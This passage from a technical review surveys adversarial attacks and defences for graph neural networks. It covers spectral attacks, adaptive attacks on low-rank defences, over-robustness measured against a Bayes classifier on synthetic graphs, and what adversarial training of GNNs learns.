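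To summarise attacks on a whole test set, one study of GNN defences plotted accuracy against the number of changed edges and measured the area between this curve and the accuracy of a model that ignores edges. A score of 0% means that the defended GNN does no better than this model, and 100% means perfect accuracy. For attacks on single nodes, the study used the whole area under the curve. Adaptive attacks lowered these scores by 40% on average compared with attacks computed on an ordinary GCN. Under adaptive attacks, almost half of the defences were less robust than an undefended GCN.

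The attacks weakened the low-rank defence most. On Cora-ML, its accuracy fell to 24% in one setting and 9% in another, and its score against attacks on the whole test set was below 2%. The successful attacks mostly added edges between nodes that already had very many. These nodes dominate the largest singular vectors, so the approximation keeps their false edges, as it does with the two hubs in the example. The same vectors extend over much of the graph, which probably explains why a few changes affected so many predictions.

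Entezari and colleagues had tried an adaptive attack on their own defence. It produced a matrix of fractional weights between nodes, which doesn't correspond to an ordinary graph, and still did less damage than the later attacks that added or removed whole edges.

Mujkanovic and colleagues then compared the singular values before and after attacks that changed 7.5% of the edges. Attacks on the low-rank defence strongly changed the large singular values, but changed the small ones less than attacks on an ordinary GCN did. Some effective attacks on the ordinary GCN also changed the large singular values, so effective attacks are not always confined to the small ones, even when there is no defence to evade.

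If a defence works by removing one band of the spectrum, that shows only that the attacks it stopped depended on that band. With images, attackers could still use the frequencies that a blur keeps. Similarly, according to Mujkanovic and colleagues, the low-rank defence for graphs would partly pass a test on graphs attacked with other models in mind, but it fails against an attack made for it. The first working version of that attack took about three days to design, compared with half an hour for an attack on the similarity filter.

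The study also found that models with higher accuracy on the clean graph tended to be more robust, whereas the non-robust-feature account of images predicts that resisting attacks often lowers accuracy. However, the robustness score is biased towards this result because it measures the area under an accuracy curve. A model that starts with higher accuracy gets a higher score, even if its accuracy falls just as fast. Comparing how much accuracy each model loses would be a fairer test.

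### Attacks guided by the spectrum

If disturbing the spectrum is enough to mislead a GNN, an attacker shouldn't need the model or the labels at all. Lin, Blaser and Wang (2022), in *Graph Structural Attack by Perturbing Spectral Distance*, tested this. They defined the spectral distance between a graph and its altered version as

√( Σ (λₖ − λₖ′)² ),

where λₖ and λₖ′ are the k-th frequencies of the two normalised Laplacians. Their attack changes the edges so as to make this distance as large as possible. The table gives a trained GCN's error rate after changes to 5% of the edges. BlogCatalog is a social network of bloggers. DICE is the earlier baseline that relies on the true class labels.

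| Attack | Cora | Citeseer | PolBlogs | BlogCatalog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.4% | 29.5% | 12.8% | 27.6% |
| Random changes | 18.9% | 30.1% | 15.3% | 28.0% |
| DICE | 20.5% | 30.8% | 20.2% | 32.9% |
| Spectral distance | 22.0% | 31.4% | 21.2% | 35.4% |
| PGD on the model's loss | 23.7% | 34.9% | 16.7% | 44.1% |
| PGD with spectral distance added | 25.5% | 35.2% | 18.8% | 45.8% |

The spectral attack did slightly more damage than DICE on all four graphs without using any labels, so the spectrum evidently helps to find harmful edges. PGD, which uses the model, did more damage than the spectral attack on three of the graphs, and most on BlogCatalog. It did less on PolBlogs, though it reached 21.6% there with a different loss function.

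The distance adds up changes at all frequencies, so the result doesn't show that the attack targets one band in particular. A faster version of the attack used only the 128 lowest and 64 highest frequencies and still raised the error on Cora to 21.2%. Lin and colleagues did not report how the low frequencies compared with the high ones, so either group might account for most of the effect.

They examined the graphs that PGD produced with and without the spectral term, after changes equal to 40% of Cora's edges. The spectral term raised the high frequencies, lowered the low ones, and led the attack to add more edges between classes. The frequencies of a normalised Laplacian add up to the number of nodes as long as every node has a link, so an attack that raises some of them must lower others. This helps explain why the low frequencies fell here, even though the edge between the two triangles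 raised the second-lowest frequency. It also makes it hard for an attack to change one band without changing the rest.

*SEA* (Wang, 2025) proposed the "spectral edge attack", which changes edge weights without adding or removing edges. It compares nearest-neighbour graphs to estimate which edges a trained GNN is most sensitive to, then doubles the weights of the top 10%. On Cora, this lowered a GCN's accuracy by 1.23 percentage points, from 89.54%, while doubling the weights of random edges raised it by 0.25 points on average. Two other GNNs lost 1.04 and 0.62 points, compared with 0.04 and 0.23 for random edges.

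The losses are small, and Wang doesn't report how much the attack's results vary between training runs. The method ranks edges using eigenvectors but doesn't select a range of graph frequencies, so its success isn't evidence that GNNs are vulnerable in a particular frequency band. Wang also doesn't report whether the selected edges link nodes of the same class, which might have shown what kind of pattern the attack disturbs.

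### The worst change to node attributes

The clearest theoretical result on where an attack falls in the graph spectrum concerns node attributes and not edges. Mafi and colleagues started from the same simplified GCN as Nettack, without the function σ. With two layers, its output is Â²XW, where W is the product of the layers' weights. A change ΔX to the attributes changes the output by

Â² ΔX W.

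They asked which ΔX of a given total size has the largest effect, measured by the largest singular value of this matrix. In the solution, which they call the separation principle, every node's attributes change in the same direction, the one that W amplifies most. The size of the change at node i is proportional to √dᵢ, where dᵢ is the node's number of links, including its link to itself. A node with dᵢ = 16 changes twice as much as a node with dᵢ = 4. The direction depends only on the trained weights, and depth affects it through W, but the sizes depend only on the graph.

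The sizes follow from how much a GCN weakens each graph frequency. A pattern at frequency 0 passes through every layer at full strength, while two layers reduce a pattern at frequency 0.5 to a quarter of its strength. The most damaging change therefore lies entirely at frequency 0. In a connected graph, only one pattern has frequency 0, and its value at node i is proportional to √dᵢ.

This pattern can hardly predict the class, and if every node has the same number of links, it has the same value everywhere and contains no information about the class. The attack disturbs the band anyway, because it shifts the class scores of all nodes in the same direction. The attribute direction, however, may well be a useful feature of the text, since a trained GCN probably amplifies words that help separate the topics, but the theorem doesn't depend on this.

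Mafi and colleagues tested the theory on ordinary GCNs with σ. They replaced either the sizes or the direction with random numbers, keeping the total size of the change the same. The table gives the accuracy on each graph.

| Graph | Attributes | Clean | Both as in the theorem | Random sizes | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | Binary | 82.6% | 65.4% | 81.1% | 82.6% |
| Citeseer | Binary | 74.6% | 62.1% | 72.2% | 74.6% |
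| Cora-ML | Continuous | 85.5% | 28.1% | 74.3% | 85.4% |
| PubMed | Continuous | 86.1% | 42.4% | 75.0% | 86.0% |

The attack needs both parts, but the comparison with random sizes overstates how much the numbers of links matter. The random sizes could be positive or negative, so the changes at neighbouring nodes partly cancelled out. When Mafi and colleagues changed every node by the same amount in the theorem's direction, the share of misclassified nodes was only 3 to 10 percentage points lower than with the full attack. Most of the attack's effect seems to come from changing all nodes in the same direction.

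The attack also worked on three small heterophilous graphs of university web pages, where fewer than 30% of edges join pages of the same class. It made the model misclassify 6.5 to 11.9 percentage points more nodes than the best gradient-based attack in the comparison did. Class labels on such graphs often change from one node to its neighbour, so most of the class information should be at high frequencies, far from a change at frequency 0. But the model under attack was still a GCN, which gives more weight to low frequencies whether or not they carry most of the class information.

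Mafi and colleagues then trained GCNs to keep their outputs stable under this change. On Cora, accuracy under the attack rose from 16.0% to 41.3%, and clean accuracy fell by half a point. They used fewer labelled nodes here, and the undefended accuracy was much lower than in the table above. On PubMed, accuracy under the attack rose only from 40.6% to 42.6%. They did not test the defence against attacks in other spectral directions, so it may have the same weakness as the low-rank approximation.

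The separation principle also gives a reason why attacks would transfer between models. The sizes depend only on the graph, so they are the same for every model. An attack computed on a GCN should therefore transfer to any other model that is sensitive to the same direction in the attributes. Mafi and colleagues applied the changes computed on a GCN to four other kinds of GNN, and divided each model's loss of accuracy by the GCN's. The ratios were 97.5% to 101.6% on Cora-ML and 99.5% to 103.8% on PubMed, both of which have continuous attributes.

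On graphs with binary attributes, the ratios were much lower, at 27% to 73% on Cora and 20% to 43% on Citeseer. Mafi and colleagues explain the difference by saying that different architectures learn the same sensitive direction from continuous attributes but not from binary ones. They don't report a direct comparison of the directions, which would make this more convincing. Near-perfect transfer is not specific to the attack in the theorem, since PGD attacks on the attributes also transferred almost perfectly on the continuous graphs. On the binary graphs, the PGD attacks kept 64% to 92% of their effect.

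If the explanation is right, two GNNs can share a vulnerability for two reasons. Both average over the same neighbours, which makes them sensitive to changes at frequency 0 even if that frequency predicts nothing. They may also have learned to use the same words, which would be a shared predictive pattern of the kind Ilyas and colleagues proposed for images. Transfer alone can't separate these causes, but a relabelling test on the altered attributes could, by showing whether a new model learns anything from them that works on clean nodes.

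## When changing edges changes the right answer

The 2019 definition of robust usefulness holds the label y fixed while the attacker changes the input. This makes sense for photographs, because anyone can see that an altered picture of a frog still shows a frog. Research on graphs adopted the definition without checking that the label still holds. If a few false edges make another class the better answer for a node, a model that switches to that class is correct, but the usual tests count it as fooled.

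### Statistics in place of a human check

Researchers can't check a large graph by eye, so they test its overall statistics, such as the distribution of edges per node that Zügner and colleagues used. Mujkanovic and colleagues left this test out of their study of defences because the distribution describes the whole graph and has no clear relation to the class of a single node.

*Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning* (Gosch, Sturm and colleagues, 2023) showed that the test can miss large changes to a graph. For example, a citation between two genetics papers and another between two physics papers can be replaced with two citations that each link a genetics paper to a physics paper. Every paper keeps the same number of links, so the degree distribution doesn't change. Repeating this swap can turn a homophilous graph into a heterophilous one without the test detecting it.

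Other statistics are not much better. *On Measuring Unnoticeability of Graph Adversarial Attacks* (Jo, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tried four such tests on Cora, including one that compares how similar nodes are to their neighbours. An attacker who took a test into account could increase the number of edges by more than 10% before the test showed a significant difference. The paper also proposes a more sensitive measure, which uses a GNN to recognise false edges, but it too measures only how easy a change is to detect.

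### A fixed budget and a node's degree

A node's degree is its number of links. Papers in Cora have 3.9 links on average, and many have only one or two, so a single false citation can make up a third or a half of a paper's links. *Minimum Topology Attacks for Graph Neural Networks* (2024) searched for the smallest number of changes that fools a GNN on each node of Cora and Citeseer, and found that this number rises with degree. *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* (Ngo, Alom and colleagues, 2026) points out that the usual way of choosing targets may include too few high-degree nodes, which makes attacks look more effective than they are.

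The problem is worse when the budget covers the whole graph. On Cora, 5% of the edges is 263 changes, and the attacker can concentrate them on a few nodes. In *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks*, Gosch, Geisler and colleagues (2023) attacked a GCN on Cora-ML with budgets of 10% and 25%. Most of the nodes that the attack caused the GCN to misclassify had more edge changes than original edges.

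### A synthetic graph with a computable right answer

To find out when such changes alter the right answer, Gosch and colleagues used artificial graphs for which they could calculate it. Their contextual stochastic block model builds a graph of 1,000 nodes in three steps:

1. Assign each node to one of two classes by a coin toss.
2. Draw the node's 21 attributes from a Gaussian distribution around the average for its class. The two class averages are K standard deviations apart.
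3. Link each pair of nodes with a probability of 0.633% if they share a class and 0.148% if they don't.

These probabilities give each node about 3.2 links within its class and 0.7 to the other class, as in Cora. A larger K makes the attributes more informative.

Gosch and colleagues then added a new node and calculated which class was more probable, given its attributes, its links and the classes of all the other nodes. The Bayes classifier always picks the more probable class, so no other classifier makes fewer errors on average, and they treated its prediction as the right answer.

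This calculation resembles the neighbours' vote, with the attributes as extra votes. A link to a node of class A multiplies the odds in favour of A by about 4.3, the ratio of the two linking probabilities. Suppose a new node has three links to class A and one to class B. The link to B cancels one of the links to A, so the links alone give odds of 4.3², or about 18 to 1, for A. If K is 1.5, attributes typical of class A multiply the odds by about 3, to about 57 to 1.

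Suppose an attacker then adds false links to class B, each of which divides the odds by 4.3. After two false links, the odds are still 3 to 1 for A. After three, they are 0.7 to 1, so B is now the right answer, even though the attacker has added fewer links than the node originally had.

Suppose a GNN predicted A for this node before the attack. If it switches to B after one or two false links, the altered graph is an adversarial example. The third link changes the right answer to B, so switching at that point is correct. If the GNN still predicts A after the third link, it is over-robust.

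### How often common budgets cross the line

The table gives the share of nodes whose right answer changed when Gosch and colleagues used the whole budget to add links to the other class. The first row gives the Bayes classifier's accuracy without the links.

| | K = 0.5 | K = 1 | K = 1.5 | K = 3 | K = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy from attributes alone | 59.0% | 68.4% | 76.5% | 92.6% | 99.3% |
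| Right answer changed by 1 edge | 11.2% | 9.1% | 6.8% | 1.9% | 0.2% |
| By 2 edges | 31.2% | 25.7% | 19.8% | 6.2% | 0.7% |
| By 4 edges | 73.0% | 66.6% | 58.1% | 25.7% | 3.4% |
| By as many edges as the node's degree | 60.0% | 55.4% | 49.1% | 21.9% | 3.2% |
| By the degree plus two | 100% | 99.4% | 92.9% | 51.7% | 9.1% |

Nettack's usual budget is the target node's degree plus two. If real graphs behaved like these do when K is 1.5 or below, an attacker who used the whole budget would change the right answer for more than nine nodes in ten. The problem nearly disappears when the attributes alone are enough to identify the class, but then there is little reason to use a GNN.

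Gosch and colleagues also proved that every added link across classes, and every removed link within a class, shifts the odds by the same amount. Which node of the other class the attacker links to therefore doesn't affect the right answer, but it can greatly affect a GNN's prediction, because the GNN receives the neighbours' attributes but not their classes.

### Which models are over-robust

Gosch and colleagues measured over-robustness by counting the changes each prediction withstood, dividing that count by the node's degree, and calculating what share of this robustness came after the right answer had changed. If the node in the example withstood four false links, only the first two would count as legitimate, so half of its robustness would be over-robustness.

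One of the several attacks used is deliberately weak. It links the target node to the nodes of the other class whose attributes are most like its own. The table gives results for K = 0.5, with an attack budget equal to each target node's degree.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Over-robustness, weak attack | Over-robustness, Nettack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributes only | 57.2% | 35.6% | 26.4% |
| GCN | 71.5% | 30.3% | 11.4% |
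| GraphSAGE | 70.6% | 32.3% | 17.7% |
| Label propagation | 89.2% | 13.7% | 5.4% |
| GCN with label propagation | 86.1% | 20.9% | 3.6% |
| GraphSAGE with label propagation | 86.4% | 21.2% | 7.4% |

Under the weak attack, all six GNN designs in the study scored between 29% and 33%, not far below the score of a network that ignores the edges. That network never changes its prediction when edges change, so it would appear perfectly robust in ordinary tests.

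Label propagation spreads known labels along the edges. It repeats the step

F ← α · D^(−1/2) A D^(−1/2) · F + (1 − α) · Y,

where F holds the current class scores and Y the known labels. The first term averages the neighbours' scores, the second pulls labelled nodes back towards their labels, and α sets the balance. To combine it with a GNN, Gosch and colleagues filled the rows of Y for unlabelled nodes with the GNN's predictions.

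Adding label propagation reduced over-robustness and, at K = 0.5, made accuracy much higher. The paper reports that it caused no loss of accuracy, but the GCN lost about a point for K of 3 or more.

Part of the improvement comes from extra information. The Bayes classifier and label propagation both use the neighbours' true classes, which a plain GNN doesn't receive. When the weak attack links a node to a class B node whose attributes look like class A, the GNN can't identify the link as evidence for B. In that case its over-robustness comes from the missing labels, and even a GNN that made the best use of its inputs would be somewhat over-robust.

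Over-robustness is also much lower under strong attacks. With K at 1.5, the GCN's score was 19.8% under the weak attack, 2.4% under Nettack and 1.4% under GR-BCD, an attack that uses the GCN's own gradients. So the GCN rarely kept its prediction for too long under the strong attacks. A low score can mean either that the GCN switched at the right moment or that it switched too early, which would be an adversarial example.

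Weak attacks can also lead to the wrong ranking of models' robustness. Under DICE, which here added random links between nodes of different classes, label propagation looked like the least robust method. After Gosch and colleagues stopped counting changes that altered the right answer, it was the most robust for K of 0.5 or less.

### Features that only appear non-robust

The Bayes classifier is a useful, non-robust feature under the 2019 definition. With K = 1 it is right 91.7% of the time, so its usefulness is 0.83. An attacker who can change as many edges as a node's degree plus two can change its prediction on 99.4% of nodes, so its robust usefulness is close to −1. Yet it makes the best possible use of the graph. When a GNN trained on similar data changes its prediction after the same edges change, it may have learned the right way to weigh a node's neighbours. Some apparent reliance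 on non-robust features in graphs may therefore be a correct response to changed evidence.

One remedy is to allow the attacker only changes that don't alter the Bayes classifier's prediction. Gosch and colleagues proved that a model classifying a newly added node can then be robust without losing accuracy, because the Bayes classifier is the most accurate classifier and has no adversarial or over-robust examples.

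The same remedy would also remove the trade-off that Tsipras and colleagues proved for their artificial data. In the example with 2,500 weak coordinates, the best classifier relies on their average, and a change of 0.1 per coordinate reverses its prediction. If its prediction defined the right answer, the attacked input would have a new label. This would make no sense for photographs, because a person can see that the animal hasn't changed. A reference classifier derived from the data can never rely on a non-robust feature, because a change is permitted only if it leaves that classifier's prediction the same. The result of Gosch and colleagues therefore depends on whether the most probable class is the right answer.

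In a citation network, changing edges may not change the right answer. A genetics paper is still about genetics after someone adds false citations to physics papers, and a model that still predicts genetics is correct, even if Gosch and colleagues would call it over-robust. Similarly, in their synthetic graphs, a coin toss sets the new node's class before the attack, so the attack changes only which class is more probable if the links are treated as genuine.

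In a fraud network, new edges sometimes change the right answer. A fraudster who makes fake friends is still a fraudster, so a detector should keep its prediction. But if a criminal takes over an honest user's account and starts to contact other criminals, the right answer has changed, and a detector that still predicts "honest" is wrong. Gosch and colleagues have this second case in mind when they recommend label propagation as a defence, though they did not test it on a fraud network.

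### Evidence from real citation networks

Nobody can compute the Bayes classifier for Cora-ML, so Gosch and colleagues looked for similar behaviour. They linked each test paper to similar-looking papers from one other class until a GCN changed its prediction. For most papers, the prediction stayed the same even after the added links outnumbered the original ones. For papers with one original link, it stayed the same through a median of more than ten added links. Adding label propagation lowered these numbers and barely changed accuracy (87.1% without it, 86.7% with it).

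Gosch and colleagues only conjecture that the most stable of these predictions are over-robust. The attack picks papers whose words resemble the target's, so it is reasonable for a model that uses the words to keep its prediction.

The synthetic model also leaves out much of what a citation network contains. It has two classes where Cora has seven, and it counts every link within a class equally, whereas a citation to a specialised paper is probably better evidence of a paper's topic than a citation to a popular methods paper. Like Cora, it has mostly nodes of low degree, which is why a node's class depends on so few links. Gosch and colleagues repeated the experiment with a second synthetic model, in which a few nodes have very many links, and found similar over-robustness. Requiring Nettack to preserve the degree distribution made almost no difference in that model.

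Attacks that change one edge allow a rough comparison. In Ngo and colleagues' tests on Cora, six published attacks each made a GCN misclassify 26% to 32% of targets by changing one edge after training. In the synthetic graphs with K between 0.5 and 1.5, changing one edge changed the right answer for only 7% to 11% of nodes. This suggests that many one-edge attacks on Cora produce genuine adversarial examples. But Ngo and colleagues deliberately included nodes of low degree and nodes the GCN had barely classified correctly, and the right answer may also be easier to change for those nodes.

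### Limits that try to keep the label fixed

The most common proposal is to give each node its own limit in addition to the budget for the whole graph. *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks* limits the changes at each node to half its original number of links, rounded down, or to a quarter on arXiv, a large citation graph. Under the one-half limit, a node with one link can't be changed directly, and a node with five links can receive two changes. *EvA* (2025) also limits changes in proportion to degree, and *Exact Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Incremental Constraint Solving* (2025) combines a budget for the whole graph with one for each node.

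These limits only partly prevent the damage. With a total budget of 25%, an attack without limits per node cut a GCN's accuracy on Cora-ML from 82.5% to 38.0%. When the attacker could change no more than half of any node's links, accuracy fell to 48.5%, so about three quarters of the loss remained. The limits also don't guarantee that the right answer stays the same, since a single change sometimes altered it in the synthetic graphs.

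In *AHSG*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tried to build the constraint into the attack. Their method mixes the GCN's internal representations of nodes from the same class, looks for a mixture that misleads the rest of the network, and then searches for edge changes that would produce it. The idea is that nodes of one class share whatever identifies the class, so a mixture of their representations should keep it. They tested the attack on synthetic graphs with K = 0.5. GraD is an earlier gradient-based attack. The last column gives the share of nodes that the Bayes classifier still got right.

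| Attack | GCN | Bayes classifier |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4% | 92.4% |
| Metattack | 65.3% | 81.0% |
| PGD | 60.7% | 83.2% |
| GraD | 59.3% | 78.3% |
| AHSG | 58.6% | 90.3% |

Metattack and GraD lowered the Bayes classifier's accuracy at least as much as the GCN's, so much of the GCN's drop under those attacks could be a correct response to changed evidence. AHSG lowered the GCN's accuracy by 13.8 points and the Bayes classifier's by only 2.1, so most of its damage probably comes from genuine adversarial examples. The GCN is vulnerable even to changes that leave the most probable class unchanged, at least on synthetic graphs where the attributes carry little information.

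## Attempts to find non-robust features in graphs

An attack that leaves a node's most probable class unchanged may exploit a bug in the GNN or reverse a useful pattern. A few papers have investigated the second possibility by looking for robust or non-robust features in graphs. The most direct attempt starts from a theorem about Laplacians that doesn't involve GNNs.

### Robust features from a graph of data points

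Garg, Sharan and colleagues (2018), in *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features*, looked for functions of ordinary data, such as images, whose values an attacker can't change much. They didn't use labels, and required only that these functions vary across data points, which excludes constants.

One method turns a dataset into a graph. Each image is a node, and an edge joins two images if the distance between them is at most T. The feature's value for an image is that node's entry in the Laplacian eigenvector with the second-smallest eigenvalue. This eigenvector varies as slowly as possible along the edges without being constant, so images that are close together tend to get similar values.

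Suppose an attacker moves every image by at most ε. The distance between two images can then change by up to 2ε, so the theorem compares two further graphs, a sparser one with threshold T − 2ε and a denser one with threshold T + 2ε. Write λ₂⁻ and λ₃⁻ for the second- and third-lowest frequencies of the sparser graph, and λ₂⁺ for the second-lowest frequency of the denser one. The list of feature values has length 1, and the attack changes it by at most

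2√2 · √( (λ₂⁺ − λ₂⁻) / (λ₃⁻ − λ₂⁻) ),

apart from a possible reversal of all the signs. In words, the feature is robust if the second frequency barely depends on the exact threshold and lies well below the third. Two lists of length 1 can't differ by more than √2 if one may reverse all the signs, so the bound is informative only when the fraction is below 1/4.

Garg and colleagues gave an example with two clusters and T equal to 6ε. Points in the same cluster are at most 4ε apart, and points in different clusters are at least 10ε apart. The thresholds 4ε, 6ε and 8ε therefore all link every pair within a cluster and no pair across clusters. As a result, the second frequency is zero in both comparison graphs, and so is the bound. The feature is constant on each cluster, and the attacker can't change its value.

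They also proved a lower bound showing that, in some settings, if this feature is not robust, no function that varies as much over the data is robust either. In their experiments, a linear classifier that used several such eigenvectors was competitive on attacked images, though the attacks came from other models, and stronger attacks might have lowered its accuracy more.

The graph in this theorem differs from the input of a GNN. Its edges depend on the pixel values, so an attacker who can move each image by at most ε cannot link the two clusters. In a citation network, the edges are part of the data, so an attacker can join any two papers with one change, however different their words are. In the earlier example of two triangles, one false edge raised the second-lowest frequency from 0 to 0.44. The theorem places no limit on such changes. It also ignores labels, so a function that fails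 its test may be useless for predicting them as well as fragile.

### Matching embeddings from a random graph

In *Adversarial Training Method for Graph Convolutional Neural Networks Based on Non-Robust Features*, Cheng, Zhu and Xin (2022) nevertheless took the result as a hint that the Laplacian of a citation network may also contain non-robust features. They also observed that false edges added by attacks affect the rank and singular values of the adjacency matrix differently from normal edges, and tend to join nodes with dissimilar attributes. Both observations describe how attacks change a graph, but neither shows whether the attacked patterns predict classes.

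Their method, VDERG, resembles the construction of the control dataset for images, in which Ilyas and colleagues changed one picture until a standard model represented it like another. VDERG starts from a random graph over the same nodes, with adjacency matrix Aᵣ. It then searches for a matrix A′ that stays within a set distance of Aᵣ and minimises

‖ f(A′, X) − f(A, X) ‖².

A is the real adjacency matrix, X holds the node attributes, and f gives the embeddings, the numbers that the GCN's second layer computes for each node. The resulting graph may have very different edges from the original, but the GCN gives its nodes nearly the same embeddings. Cheng and colleagues call what they extract this way non-robust features.

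For the attributes, VDERG starts from random values and looks for a table X′ that minimises

‖ X′ᵀLX′ − XᵀLX ‖²,

where L is the Laplacian. This matches how the attributes vary along the edges. In the English machine translation of the paper, the formula doesn't contain the GCN, so it can't pick out the attributes that the GCN relies on.

VDERG trains one GCN on the extracted edges and original attributes, and a second on the original edges and extracted attributes, both with the original labels. VDERG repeats the extraction as the networks change, and averages the two networks' embeddings to classify each node.

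Cheng and colleagues report that VDERG beat the best competing method on clean data by 0.84% on Cora, 1.25% on Citeseer and 0.32% on PubMed. When Metattack changed 20% of the edges in Cora, the margin was 6.91%. The translated tables don't fully support these figures. The main comparison contains a single series of results with no method names and several gaps. Its clean figure for Citeseer is 76.55%, higher than VDERG's 75.01%, although the text says that VDERG did best. A second table gives 84.48% on clean Citeseer for a version that extracts only edge patterns, far above the full method, and two other entries in that column repeat the full method's results on Cora. The rows for Cora do agree with the text:

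| Edges changed by Metattack | Edge patterns only | Attribute patterns only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 85.51% | 74.46% | 84.26% |
| 5% | 83.82% | 73.31% | 83.98% |
| 10% | 82.10% | 73.02% | 82.72% |
| 20% | 80.19% | 72.18% | 80.23% |

Adding the attribute patterns made almost no difference under attack, and the differences between the first and last columns are within the variation between runs.

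Better accuracy under Metattack would not show that the extracted patterns predict labels, even if every table were correct. VDERG matches embeddings, so it finds whatever edges the GCN treats as equivalent. Suppose a genetics paper cites two other genetics papers, and the extracted graph replaces them with two others that use similar words. The embedding hardly changes, but the pattern is ordinary homophily. VDERG doesn't distinguish this case from one where a different set of edges could produce the same embedding only because of a quirk of that GCN.

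The training may also help for a simpler reason. Many edges in a random graph join papers on different topics. A GCN trained to predict the right classes on such a graph will probably learn to give more weight to a paper's own words, and false edges will then do less damage. To measure this effect, one could train the same system on random graphs without the extraction step.

Unlike the relabelled images, VDERG's training data keep content that predicts the correct class. Each network receives either the original words or the original citations, with the correct labels, so it can learn the classes from the original data whatever the extracted patterns contain.

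### Patterns that stay predictive under attack

In *IDEA*, Tao, Cao and colleagues (2023) proposed a defence that tries to learn only what they call causal features, which are patterns whose relation to the class stays the same under every kind of attack. In their credit-scoring example, a person's financial situation is a hidden cause that determines the credit score and partly determines the person's attributes and friendships.

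Let Z be the representation that the GNN computes for a node, Y the node's class, and D the category of attack. Z_N is the representation of a neighbour. IDEA tries to make this quantity as large as possible:

I(Z, Y) − I(Y, D | Z) − I(Y, D | Z_N).

The mutual information I(Z, Y) measures how much Z reveals about the class. The second term is zero if the category of attack reveals nothing more about the class once Z is known. The third term applies the same condition to neighbours, because a change near one node also affects the nodes around it.

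These quantities are hard to compute, so IDEA approximates them with the losses of two classifiers, one of which also receives D. During training, the program attacks the graph to make the first term as small as possible. Another network sorts the attacked nodes into categories that differ as much as possible, so that the GNN trains on a variety of attacks.

Tao and colleagues report that IDEA was the best defence in their comparison under all five attacks on all five datasets. Their proof that IDEA learns the causal features assumes linear relations between the variables.

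A causal feature in this sense is close to a robust feature, but IDEA tries to exclude the influence of the attacker's changes, which are absent from a clean graph. A non-robust feature, by contrast, predicts labels in clean graphs too. IDEA could therefore work just as well if attacks exploited only bugs. The same is true of later defences of this type, such as the one by Cui and colleagues, which separates a node's representation into parts and adds geometric constraints to the decision boundaries. Connecting such a defence with non-robust features would require showing that the information it discards predicts the classes of clean nodes.

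### What adversarial training of GNNs learns

Adversarially trained image models resist attacks but lose some clean accuracy, which fits the view that they give up useful patterns. This effect is harder to measure on graphs, because in the usual benchmarks the test nodes are already in the graph during training. A model could store the clean graph and use it in place of the attacker's version. In *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks*, Gosch and colleagues proved that such a model is perfectly robust without losing accuracy, although it has learned nothing about which patterns are robust.

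Something similar happened in practice. Earlier work first trained a GNN on the clean graph and used its predictions as extra labels for the unlabelled nodes. Gosch and colleagues found that most of the reported robustness came from these extra labels rather than from the adversarial training. One flexible GNN lost almost no accuracy under very strong attacks because it had memorised which attributes went with which predicted label. Gosch and colleagues therefore kept the test nodes out of the training graph in their main experiments.

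They also used GNNs that can change how they combine neighbours, unlike the GCN. The main one, GPRGNN, computes

softmax( Σ γₖ Âᵏ H ), with k from 0 to 10.

H holds the numbers that a small neural network computes from each node's own attributes. Multiplying by Âᵏ combines these numbers across nodes up to k steps apart, and softmax turns the result into class probabilities. The model learns the weights γₖ during training. If only γ₀ is nonzero, the model ignores the edges. Some weights can also be negative, which lets the model respond to differences between a node and its neighbours.

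The table compares standard and adversarial training of GPRGNN. The attacker could change up to 25% of the graph's edges, but no more than half of any node's edges. WikiCS is a network of linked Wikipedia articles.

| Graph | Standard, clean | Standard, attacked | Adversarial, clean | Adversarial, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML | 83.5% | 57.0% | 83.3% | 74.4% |
| Cora | 81.8% | 61.7% | 82.4% | 70.0% |
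| Pubmed | 78.8% | 54.0% | 80.5% | 74.7% |
| WikiCS | 72.8% | 49.7% | 73.3% | 62.8% |
| Squirrel | 40.0% | 28.4% | 37.8% | 33.8% |

Adversarial training greatly reduced the damage from the attacks without clearly lowering clean accuracy, except perhaps on Squirrel, the heterophilous graph. On CIFAR-10, it lowered clean accuracy by more than four points. If the standard GNNs had owed some of their accuracy to fragile edge patterns that no other features could replace, adversarial training should have lowered clean accuracy on the graphs too. Perhaps these models were mostly sensitive to the attacked edges without relying on them.

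There are other explanations. Robust patterns may correctly predict the same nodes as the fragile ones, so losing the fragile ones would not lower accuracy. The adversarially trained models also used predicted labels for unlabelled nodes, which may have raised their clean accuracy and hidden a drop caused by adversarial training. The standard errors are often one to three points, so the experiment could have missed a small drop.

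The learned weights show how the models used the edges. On Citeseer, standard training gave a filter that mainly passed low graph frequencies. Adversarial training without a per-node limit reversed this preference, and the weights resembled those other researchers had found for graphs whose edges contain no information. On a small social network of karate club members, the model almost ignored the edges. With a per-node limit, adversarial training on Citeseer gave a filter that still favoured low frequencies but used more of the spectrum.

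The perturbation set therefore strongly affects what adversarial training removes. An attacker who can replace all of a node's links can reverse any pattern in them, including the neighbours' vote. A model that learns to ignore edges in response may be over-robust. The weights also don't show whether a pattern the model stopped using had predicted the classes of new nodes.

Wu, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Robustness of Graph Neural Networks against Adversarial Attacks*, explain the benefit of adversarial training without appealing to non-robust features. They added adversarial examples to a GCN's training data in growing proportions. On PubMed, accuracy rose from 73.7% with no adversarial examples to 77.3% at a proportion of 6%, then fell to 67.3% at 10%. They think a moderate number of unusual edges helps by making the training graph more varied, while too many add noise.

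### How far attacks transfer between GNNs

Although Nettack's false edges misled several kinds of model, the 2024 study found that most attacks transferred weakly between GNN architectures. It compared the accuracy of a target model under two attacks, one made for another model and one made for the target itself:

transfer rate = (accuracy under the transferred attack − accuracy under its own attack) / accuracy under its own attack.

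A rate of zero means the transferred attack did as much damage as one made for the target model, and a higher rate means weaker transfer. Wu and colleagues used Metattack to change 5% of the edges. Attacks made for GAT, a GNN that learns how much attention to pay to each neighbour, transferred best. Transferred attacks worked well against GCNs and least well against GAT and APPNP, which spreads predictions over longer distances.

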